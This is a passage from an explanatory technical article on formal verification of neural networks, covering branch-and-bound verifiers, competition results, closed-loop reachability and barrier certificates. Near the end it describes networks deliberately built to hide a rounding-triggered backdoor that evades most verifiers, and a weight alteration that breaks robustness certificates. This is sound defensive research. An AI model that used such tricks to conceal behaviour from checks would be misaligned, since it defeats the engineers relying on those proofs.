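These three cases prove that *y* never exceeds 2. A fourth was unnecessary because fixing A as inactive already gave a tight enough bound. A network with *n* neurons may have 2ⁿ cases, so the method is practical only if the bounds remove most of them early.

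Splitting on a neuron also gives the verifier information about the inputs. If A is inactive, *x*₁ + *x*₂ can't be positive, but a bound over the whole box doesn't use this. The verifier can add *β*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) to a lower bound, for any *β* of zero or more. The added term is never positive when A is inactive, so the new bound is still valid, and a good choice of *β* raises its minimum over the box. This is the β in α,β-CROWN. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of cases at once, which is a large part of the method's advantage over older solvers.

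The same search finds faults. In the three-neuron network that passed eleven tests, one case has the first neuron active and the other two inactive. For *x* between 4.2 and 4.5, the output is then *x* − 4.2. Its highest value is 0.3, at *x* = 4.5, and that input is a counterexample.

### Exact encodings

Engineers can also write the whole network as a list of constraints and give it to a general solver. Mixed-integer programming finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with output *a*, whose incoming value *z* lies between −2 and 2, the constraints are

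*a* ≥ 0, *a* ≥ *z*, *a* ≤ 2*d*, *a* ≤ *z* + 2(1 − *d*)

where *d* is either 0 or 1. If *d* is 1, the constraints force *a* to equal *z*, and if *d* is 0, they force *a* to be 0. The solver then looks for the largest possible sum of the two outputs and finds 2.

Solvers usually begin by letting *d* take fractional values. The highest *a* that the constraints then allow is *z*/2 + 1, the same line as in linear bound propagation, so the solver also starts from a bound of 3 and has to branch to improve it. Because the limits of −2 and 2 appear in the constraints, tighter limits give a better starting bound. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN therefore calculates tight limits for every neuron before passing the problem to an integer programming solver.

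*Reluplex* checks whether any input produces a forbidden output, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. Each neuron gets one variable for the value entering it and another for its output. The algorithm first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints while ignoring the ReLUs, then repairs any neuron whose output isn't the ReLU of the value entering it.

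Suppose it looks for an output of 2.6 in the two-neuron network. The linear constraints alone allow A to output 2 and B to output 0.6 when both inputs are zero, even though the values entering the neurons are then zero. Setting both inputs to 1 fixes A but leaves B with an incoming value of 0. Lowering *x*₂ to 0.4 fixes B but breaks A. If the fixes keep undoing one another, the algorithm considers separately the cases where a neuron is active and where it is inactive. Here every case ends in a contradiction, which proves that no input gives 2.6.

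It splits a neuron only when it has to. In the ACAS Xu experiments, many neurons never had to be split, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more.

NeuralSAT, a more recent verifier, also learns from contradictions. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron is never active without the second. Once the solver derives this rule, it can skip every other case in which the third is active and the second is not. In a large network, one such rule may remove a huge number of cases.

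### Why no known method is fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given box is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, and that every other problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into a question about a ReLU network. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore also solve all those problems quickly, including many scheduling, routing and logic puzzles for which decades of work have found no fast method.

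The translation from logic is short enough to show. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "P or not Q or R" fails only if P is false, Q is true and R is false. The neuron

max(0, 1 − *p* − (1 − *q*) − *r*)

outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. A network with one such neuron per clause can subtract all their outputs from 1. The result is 1 only if every clause is true. A few more neurons reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The question whether the network can output 1 is then the same as the question whether the formula can be true.

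In the worst case, each extra neuron may double the work, in which case a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more neurons. But NP-completeness describes the hardest networks anyone could construct, and a trained network may be nothing like them. It doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Even networks built from logical formulas can be manageable. Four verifiers decided all 100 of those in the 2026 competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

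A counterexample is a short list of numbers that takes a fraction of a second to check, but a proof that none exists may consist of millions of cases, and nobody knows how to make all such proofs short.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues used their algorithm on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each. They proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course, and that it always gives this advice when the intruder is far enough away. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs don't alter the advice.

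These results cover every combination of distance, angle and speed within the stated limits, but only for the specific property proved. A network that never outputs "clear of conflict" in a dangerous encounter may still recommend a turn in the wrong direction, and whether the aircraft then avoid each other depends on how both move.

The competition still uses ten properties from this work. It checks four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Kaulen and colleagues report that by 2025 each run had a limit of 116 seconds. In 2026 three verifiers decided all 186 problems within the limit, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT, a French verifier, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems in the results, excluding startup time.

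Better hardware explains only part of this. Most of the leading tools now run on GPUs, but nnenum solved 183 of the 186 problems using only ordinary processors.

The 47 counterexamples matter as much as the proofs. In a quarter of the combinations of network and property, the network violates the property, although the networks performed about as well as the original tables over 10 million simulated encounters. Some violations may be harmless, for example if a score is slightly out of order in a situation that aircraft rarely meet. The verifier can't determine which violations are harmless, but it gives engineers an exact input to examine for each one.

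### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Seven tools finished the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN solved the most problems in the main track, 2,575, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082 others. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437.

In July 2026 the organisers ran thirteen tools on a larger main track, with 24 sets of problems instead of 16. The leading results out of 3,373 problems were:

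| Verifier | Proved | Counterexamples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |

The totals for the two years aren't comparable, because the problems changed. The 2026 total also depends heavily on the 1,080 sentence-classification problems, all of which the two leaders solved. Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 190 were in five sets of image-classification problems.

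Vibecheck was a new program that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines most of the methods described above, including interval-like bounds, adjustable slopes, integer programming and branch and bound. The organisers counted none of its main-track answers as wrong.

A new format for writing properties also lets engineers refer to several networks at once, or to several runs of the same network. After retraining, engineers could try to prove that the outputs of the old and new networks stay close for every input in a box, instead of comparing them on millions of random inputs. Tool support for the format is still incomplete, and only some tools took part in the problem sets that require it.

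### Soundness, completeness and speed

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, defines soundness and completeness, the two qualities engineers look for in a verifier. A sound verifier reports that a property holds only if it does. A complete verifier also decides every question it accepts, given enough time and memory.

Interval and linear bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete. They take little longer to compute than running the network, but they often return "unknown", as they did for the two-neuron network. Adding branch and bound makes the method complete for ReLU networks, but makes its running time unpredictable. A sampling tool such as SobolBox, by contrast, is not sound.

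The 2026 results show roughly what completeness adds. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, tries linear bounds without splitting, and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982. An attack is therefore enough to find most of the known violations, but most of the proofs needed more than simple bounds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple because it ran without a GPU and because the proposers of three sets had already removed the problems that simple bounds could prove.

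If a complete verifier reaches its time limit without an answer, for example after 100 seconds, engineers learn nothing about the property, and the verifier has been no better than an incomplete one. A verifier that is sound in theory can also give wrong answers because of software bugs and rounding errors.

Some wrong answers from verifiers would be hard to notice. On 200 problems with vision transformers, a type of image network, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold. No other tool proved more than 123, and ACT did much worse than the leaders on most other image problems. The proposers of the problem set had removed problems for which an attack easily found a counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues include the proposers' warning that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. The 77 extra proofs therefore need checking by another method before anyone relies on them.

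No single verifier is best for every network. König tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images for each. The property was local robustness, meaning that the classification stays the same when every pixel of a given image changes by up to a set amount, here 1.2 per cent of the brightness range. Of 2,500 problems on handwritten digits with ReLU networks, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five tools that ran on ordinary processors, but only 42 by all five. For the three GPU tools, the figures were 2,308 and 948. An engineer whose verifier runs out of time therefore has good reason to try another.

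### Large networks and large input sets

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2026:

| Problems | Weights and biases | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
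| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger of the two vision transformers, but the verifier proved every VGG16 property because the input sets are small. They range from changes to a single pixel to small changes to the whole image. If only one pixel changes, the inputs to most neurons barely vary, so those neurons stay either active or inactive. A neuron that never switches is exactly linear over the input set, so it adds no error to the bounds and needs no split.

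The two-neuron network shows the same effect. If *x*₁ runs only from 0.5 to 0.7 and *x*₂ from 0 to 0.2, both neurons are always active, so the output is exactly 2*x*₁ and the linear bound gives the true maximum of 1.4 at the first attempt. A network with a few hundred neurons might be infeasible to verify if all of them can switch, even though a network with a billion neurons that never switch would be easy.

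Relusplitter, a tool from George Mason University, supports this explanation. It rewrites a network to have more neurons that can switch without changing the function the network computes, and this makes the same property harder to prove. For example, if the value *z* entering a neuron always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron returns *z*. The expression 2 + max(0, *z* − 2) − max(0, 2 − *z*) also equals *z*, but it contains two neurons that can switch, and a verifier has to bound both.

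The contrast in the table is partly due to selection, because the vision transformer set includes only problems that were neither easy to prove nor easy to refute. Transformers also contain operations that are harder than ReLUs to bound with straight lines.

A high success rate can also result from a very small input set. In one group of problems, the task is to determine whether a robot's image classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The winner proved 93 of these 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. The specification lets each pixel vary independently within its limits, so a counterexample may be a combination of pixels that no camera movement could produce. Before engineers rely on a proof, they need to know which inputs it covers and whether those are the inputs that matter.

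### Training networks that are easier to verify

Ordinary image classifiers often fail robustness checks because they aren't robust. On 2,500 problems using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, König's three GPU tools together decided 2,364, and 2,262 of those had a counterexample. Better verifiers can't prove the properties in those 2,262 problems because they are false, so the networks would have to change for them to hold.

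In adversarial training, developers run a gradient attack on each training example and train the network on the altered version. This makes the network more resistant to attacks, but its neurons may still combine in ways that make the verifier's bounds loose. Certified training instead includes those bounds in the quantity that training minimises. With interval bounds, each training step calculates the worst output that the intervals allow for each image and adjusts the weights to improve it. The network then learns weights for which simple bounds are tight.

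This reduces accuracy. For the two-neuron network, the interval bound is 4 because *x*₂ enters the neurons with opposite signs. The network *y* = 2 · max(0, *x*₁) has the same true maximum of 2, and its interval bound is exactly 2. But it ignores *x*₂, so when *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1, it outputs 0 while the original outputs 1. If the task depends on *x*₂, the network that is easier to verify is less accurate.

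Developers can reduce the cost by combining the two kinds of training. Ladner and colleagues include a set of problems by Konstantin Kaulen, based on six image classifiers trained in this way. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
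| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Networks with ordinary training classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. When developers train networks to allow proofs that changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 don't affect the answer, accuracy falls to about 84 per cent. For changes of up to 8 levels, which few people would notice in a photograph, it falls to about 57 per cent. An error rate of over 40 per cent would be unacceptable in most safety-critical uses, even with such proofs.

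The share of images proved robust depends on the verifier as well as the network. For changes of 2 levels on CIFAR-10, the share is 60.3 per cent for the wide network and 66.0 per cent for the standard one, but the wide network has more than twice as many undecided images. If all the undecided images were robust, the shares would be 74.6 and 72.6 per cent. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, and a faster verifier might show it.

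Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs reached the time limit without an answer, using about 35 days of computing time in total. Kaulen calls verification a major bottleneck for further progress in this kind of training. In the 2026 competition, the winner solved 38 of 60 problems chosen from these runs, including some it had previously failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

These percentages all describe test images. A new picture from a camera in service has no proof until a verifier has run on it, and for a hard picture that may take too long for the machine to use the result. The proof would also show only that small changes to the picture don't change its classification. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, a verifier may well prove that it makes the same mistake for every similar image.

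## Can the whole control loop be verified?

A proof about a network's output covers one run of the network, but a controller runs repeatedly, and each output moves the machine, which changes the next input. Engineers call the network and the machine together a closed loop.

A closed loop can be unsafe even if every output is correct. One standard property of the ACAS Xu networks is that they command a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network that alternated each second between strong left and strong right turns would satisfy this property, but the aircraft would never change heading by more than 3 degrees and would fly almost straight at the intruder. A wrong output can also be harmless, because the network may correct it a second later.

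### Searching backwards from a collision

In 2022 Bak and Tran tried to prove that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions over the full range of speeds and angles used in the networks' training. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft carries out every advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A real system must handle much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

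They round the state of the encounter before the network receives it: positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. The network then gives the same advisory throughout each small cell of states, so one run settles the advisory for the whole cell. The search starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into cells. A collision here means that the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have lost vertical separation. There are 1,267,200 cells, counting the different previous advisories.
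2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. This calculation is exact, because a given turn at constant speed follows a linear formula that also works in reverse.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set, and keep the states in which they order the turn in question.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no path leads to that collision. If the aircraft get more than 60,760 feet apart (about 18.5 kilometres), where the system is inactive, the search has found a complete path to a collision.

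The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the paths with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range but couldn't get clear. In another, the aircraft was moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network.

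Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran required the aircraft to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. But those speeds, 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres an hour, are faster than an airliner cruises, and the collisions returned at 964 feet per second. The proof also applies only if the aircraft rounds its measurements in the same way. It checks for collisions only once a second, and two fast aircraft meeting head-on can cross the whole collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets could cover the moments in between.

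Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the extreme ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, spread evenly over the operating range. When both aircraft flew at the same height, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft also converged vertically, all 150 million encounters produced about seven collisions, none with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

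### Following the machine forwards

Most tools for closed loops start from the initial states and work forwards. They calculate an enclosure of the reachable set, which, unlike an estimate from samples, is certain to contain every state the system can reach. For each control period, the tool takes these steps:

1. Enclose the possible states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over that shape, usually by bound propagation.
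3. Calculate everywhere the machine can go during the period if it applies any output within those bounds.
4. Check whether this region overlaps the unsafe states, then start the next period from the states possible at the end of this one.

If no region overlaps the unsafe states, the tool has proved the system safe up to the chosen time horizon. An overlap is inconclusive, because the regions may include states that the machine can't reach.

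A small example shows how the over-estimates build up. A vehicle is *x* metres from the centre of its lane, and once a second a network with two neurons moves it sideways by

*u* = 0.5 · max(0, −*x*) − 0.5 · max(0, *x*)

This equals −*x*/2, so the vehicle halves its distance from the centre every second. If it starts within 1 metre of the centre, interval bounds put *u* between −0.5 and 0.5, and the new position, *x* + *u*, between −1.5 and 1.5. These bounds treat *x* and *u* as unrelated, so they include cases where a vehicle on the right steers further right. Linear bounds preserve most of the relationship between them and give −0.75 to 0.75.

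| Seconds | True furthest distance | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.75 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.25 m | 0.56 m |
| 5 | 0.03 m | 7.6 m | 0.24 m |
| 10 | 0.001 m | 58 m | 0.06 m |

If the edge of the lane is 1.8 metres from the centre, interval bounds fail to prove the vehicle safe after only two seconds. Splitting the starting set at zero solves the problem for linear bounds. On each side, one neuron is active and the other inactive, so the bounds are exact.

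The shape of the enclosure causes a further error, called the wrapping effect. Suppose the motion rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees in each period, and the tool draws a new upright box around it each time. Each box is about 1.4 times as wide as the one before. After eight periods the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide as the set. Tools reduce this error by using more flexible shapes, or polynomials that describe how the final state depends on the initial one.

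### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compare them every year on shared problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's round, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. For ten of the benchmarks, at least one tool gave an answer in every case, by either a proof or a counterexample. These are some of the running times for three of the tools, where a dash means no answer for the full starting set:

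| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Car driving to a target | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | – | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | – |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
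| Quadcopter | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | – | – | – |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | – | – | – |

The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, whereas verifiers have proved properties of single outputs for networks with over a hundred million weights. The starting sets are often small too. The car driving to a target starts within a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading known to within 0.01 radians. The quadcopter's position and velocity can each vary by 0.4 either way, but it must start exactly level and not rotating. JuliaReach could prove the quadcopter safe only with these ranges cut to a hundredth, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

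The cart controller updates every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 steps, and each step can add to the error. CORA completed a proof after every starting range was shrunk to 40 per cent of its original width, which left about 2.6 per cent of the starting volume. For the spacecraft, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its enclosure of the possible states grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, a speed limit that rises with distance from the target, because it is a nonlinear condition on the spacecraft's position and velocity.

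Developers trained one of the robot's two controllers on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard controller.

The tools also found that a controller for a simple model of an aeroplane and one of the two double pendulum controllers violated their specifications. Another benchmark uses nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. Its specification must hold for every response the pilot may choose, but the tools tested only fixed rules for choosing the response. They found violations for three of the four initial descent rates and proved safety for the fourth only under those rules. The specification requires 100 feet of vertical separation while the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from passing each other, so the violations aren't near collisions.

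The verification result can depend on how often the controller updates. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification if it updates 20 times a second. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as acting continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails.

### Small controllers for large planners

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, measured how a controller's size affects the proof. Larger networks followed the desired path more closely, so the true reachable set shrank, but the calculated enclosure of that set grew. With a network of 756 neurons, the enclosure grew without limit even though the simulated paths stayed close together.

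One solution is to keep the large network out of the control loop. A planner with millions of weights proposes a path, and a controller with two hidden layers of eight neurons steers the machine along it. Once the path is fixed, a verifier only has to handle the small controller. It took 36 minutes to prove that a quadcopter with 12 state variables would pass an obstacle safely during a five-second flight.

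That is too slow to do in flight, so Nath and colleagues verify a library of paths in advance. The machine then follows the verified path closest to the one the planner proposes. In a test with a simpler quadcopter, 78.5 per cent of the planner's paths were safe when flown directly and 94.4 per cent when the small controller followed them. The verified paths were safe from every state in the starting set.

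Nath and colleagues also give an example in which a million simulations contained only seven collisions, while the enclosure overlapped the obstacle. Only the seven collisions prove that a collision is possible, although the researchers treat the overlap as immediate proof.

### Working from both ends

Errors build up with every step, so shorter calculations are more accurate. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates most of the steps forwards from the starting states and the last few backwards from the unsafe states or the goal.

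To prove that the system avoids danger, they compute a set that contains every state that *may* lead to an unsafe one in the remaining steps, and possibly some other states. The proof succeeds if none of the forward sets touches the unsafe states and the last one also doesn't overlap this set. To prove that the system reaches its goal, they compute a set that contains only states that *must* lead there whatever the disturbances, though it may omit some of them. The last forward set must lie entirely inside this set.

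Backward steps take a lot of computation because the method must work out which inputs would make the network produce a given movement. It starts with the whole operating domain and repeatedly cuts away states that can't lead to the target. For a car controller with 1,000 neurons, FABRIC took about 13 minutes to prove both properties using 47 forward steps and three backward steps, compared with 49 minutes for forward analysis alone. For an easy problem with an oscillating cart, FABRIC was several times slower than forward analysis. For an aircraft's attitude control, with six state variables, forward analysis needed up to two hours to cover one second of motion, and FABRIC took about twice as long to prove both properties.

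### Errors in the estimated state

A controller acts on an estimate of the machine's state, which may be wrong. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis calculates the worst outcome that such errors can cause. Let *l*(*x*) be the safety margin in state *x*, positive when the state is safe and zero or negative when it isn't. The value *V*(*x*, *t*) is the smallest margin that the worst possible errors can produce between time *t* and the end. At the end, *V* equals *l*. Earlier values follow by working backwards in small steps:

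*V*(*x*, *t*) = min( *l*(*x*), lowest *V* among the possible next states )

Every state with a positive value is safe. Suppose the vehicle in the lane misjudges its position by up to 0.2 metres, so that each correction can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. The worst errors can push a vehicle that starts at the centre almost 0.2 metres to one side, but no further. The edge is 1.8 metres away, so the value at the centre is at least 1.6.

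*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this to an aircraft that must stay within 10 metres of the centreline while taxiing for 20 seconds. A simple formula steers the aircraft using a neural network's estimates of its position and heading. The aircraft stayed safe under worst-case estimation errors within limits that covered 99.68 per cent of the errors in test data.

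About one error in 300 was therefore larger than the proof allows. If the network made ten independent estimates a second, nearly half of all 20-second runs would include at least one such error. The guarantee would not cover those runs, though a single large error may do no harm, because the analysis assumes the worst error it allows at every moment.

Lin and colleagues also compared their method with a tool that propagates sets, using a rover with one obstacle in its path. Both calculated the region from which the rover might hit the obstacle. The other tool's region was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because its errors built up.

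Hamilton–Jacobi analysis avoids this build-up by storing a value at every point of a grid over the states. With 100 points per axis, the grid holds 100 million values for three state variables and time, but 10²⁴ for a quadcopter's 12 state variables alone. The stored values are approximate, so a strict proof would also need a bound on the numerical error.

### Certificates for unlimited time

A proof for a few seconds can sometimes cover all later times. The linear bounds showed that a vehicle within 1 metre of the lane's centre is within 0.75 metres a second later. It is then back inside the starting set, so the same argument applies to every later second.

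A barrier function makes this argument general. It assigns a number *B*(*x*) to every state, and for a fixed controller that acts in steps it must meet three conditions:

- *B*(*x*) is zero or more in every starting state.
- *B*(*x*) is negative in every unsafe state.
- If *B*(*x*) is zero or more, it is still zero or more after the next step.

The system can then never reach an unsafe state. For the vehicle, *B*(*x*) = 1 − |*x*| works. When the machine moves continuously, the last condition instead limits how fast *B* may fall. The rate of change of *B* plus *αB*(*x*) must be at least zero, where *α* is a positive constant. This limit tightens as *B* approaches zero, so *B* can't become negative.

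A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. For the vehicle, *x*² works, because each step divides it by four. The state must also stay inside the region where engineers have checked the conditions.

Close to the target, the function barely falls in each step, so verifiers need a small tolerance. In an example from the α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues, the function must fall by at least a tenth of its value in each step, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. This proves only that the function eventually drops to about 10⁻⁵, so the system is guaranteed to settle near the target but not exactly on it.

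A suitable function for a complicated machine is hard to find by hand, so researchers train a second network to act as the certificate. Training pushes this network to meet the conditions at sampled states, which doesn't guarantee that it meets them elsewhere. When Nath and colleagues tested an unverified barrier network, only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues verify such networks for every state. They divide the states into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and calculate linear bounds on the network, its slope and the machine's motion. If the bounds don't settle whether a region meets the conditions, the method splits that region along its longest edge. They verified a network with 512 neurons in 145 seconds on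 an old graphics card, while the general-purpose solver dReal ran out of time. Their hardest problem took 36 minutes and about three million regions, even though its network had only 128 neurons. None of their machines had more than four state variables.

In two of their six problems, the machine has a control input, and the proof shows that in every state some permitted action keeps the system safe, but not that a particular controller will choose it. To rely on such a certificate, engineers need a filter that overrides the controller whenever its choice would break the certificate's condition.

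### The machine, the disturbances and the time horizon

Each result depends on what its authors assumed about the world outside the network:

| Method | Model of the machine | Disturbances and errors | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bak and Tran's backward search | Ideal turns, constant speeds, straight-flying intruder | None | The whole encounter, checked once a second |
| Competition tools | Known equations of motion | None, or within fixed limits | 0.4 to 40 seconds |
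| FABRIC | Known equations, in separate time steps | Within fixed limits | A fixed number of steps |
| Hamilton–Jacobi analysis | Known equations of motion | Within fixed limits, including errors in the estimated state | A fixed time, up to 20 seconds for the taxiing aircraft |
| Vertovec and colleagues' barrier functions | Known equations, limited control inputs | None | Unlimited |
| Lyapunov function in the tutorial | Known equations, in separate time steps | None | Unlimited |

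When engineers don't know a machine's equations of motion, they can train another network to predict how it moves. Nath and colleagues did this for a wheeled vehicle, using two million simulated movements, and verified the controller and the predicting network together. Such a proof covers the predicted motion, so it applies to the real vehicle only if the permitted disturbances are large enough to include every prediction error.

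## Why might a proved property fail in the real system?

Even if a proof allows for every prediction error, the real system may still violate the property. The onboard computer may calculate slightly different numbers from the network in the proof, or the verifier may contain a bug. The property may also leave out something that matters on the runway or the road.

### Rounding and the order of addition

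Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact numbers. The computer that runs it uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. Single precision, a common format for networks, keeps 24 binary digits. It can store 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the whole number between them, so the computer rounds 16,777,217 down. The result of a sum then depends on the order:

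(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Double precision, with 53 binary digits, gives 1 both times.

A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and because the computer rounds as it adds, the total can depend on the order of addition. That order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. A network with fixed weights is therefore exactly repeatable only if the machine and its software are fixed too.

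Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit the effect of the order of addition on rounding. One of their neurons adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it again, which gives 512. If the huge number comes first, rounding wipes out each 1 as the computer adds it, and the result is 0. They attached such neurons to a handwritten-digit classifier so that an unexpected sum made the network give wrong answers. Its accuracy was 98.11 per cent in normal operation and 0.11 per cent when these neurons were triggered.

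Ordinary changes could set off the trigger. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, a widely used library, one of the networks misclassified almost every image when it received them one at a time, but worked normally on batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on four of these networks. None of the verifiers found the hidden behaviour in a network that reacted to the number of digits or in the one with the 512 ones. All eight found it in the easiest network, and four found it in the remaining one, a result Szász and colleagues attributed to luck. The verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by widening their bounds to guarantee that they contain the exact output. But a verifier that adds the 512 ones in the listed order has nothing to round, so its bounds don't include 0.

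These networks were built to deceive. Szász and colleagues ran the one with the 512 ones in eight set-ups, and it never misbehaved. They argue that a verifier should still catch it, because nobody can list every order in which a complex computer might carry out the operations.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also examined ordinary networks. Murray started with an existing certifier that computes in exact fractions and had already been formally proved correct. It certifies an image if the winning class leads every other class by more than *Lε*, where *L* is a Lipschitz constant for the lead and *ε* is the permitted change to the image. For three normally trained networks, Murray found pairs of images that broke a certificate, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At commonly tested sizes of change, such as 0.3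 for handwritten digits, the search broke no certificate for any test image.

Murray made rounding errors a serious problem with a small alteration to a network's weights. The alteration added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. With exact numbers the two steps almost cancel, but in single precision they made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the permitted change that the network classified differently. With a similar alteration to a network for small colour photographs, the number was 370, or 7.9 per cent of the certified images. Training could in principle also produce large values that cancel, so the problem could arise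 without an attacker.

Rounding also affects ordinary counterexamples, since an input that breaks the limit on one computer may not break it on another. In the 2025 competition, whether 51 proofs by four verifiers counted as correct depended on the organisers' choice of tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues accepted them under the exact rule and rejected them under a tolerance of one in a million.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to be replayed with the same software and its input to meet the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the limit by up to 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but it no longer overrules another tool's proof. They note that using the same software makes the verdicts reproducible but can't settle borderline cases for every other computer.

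### Proofs that allow for rounding

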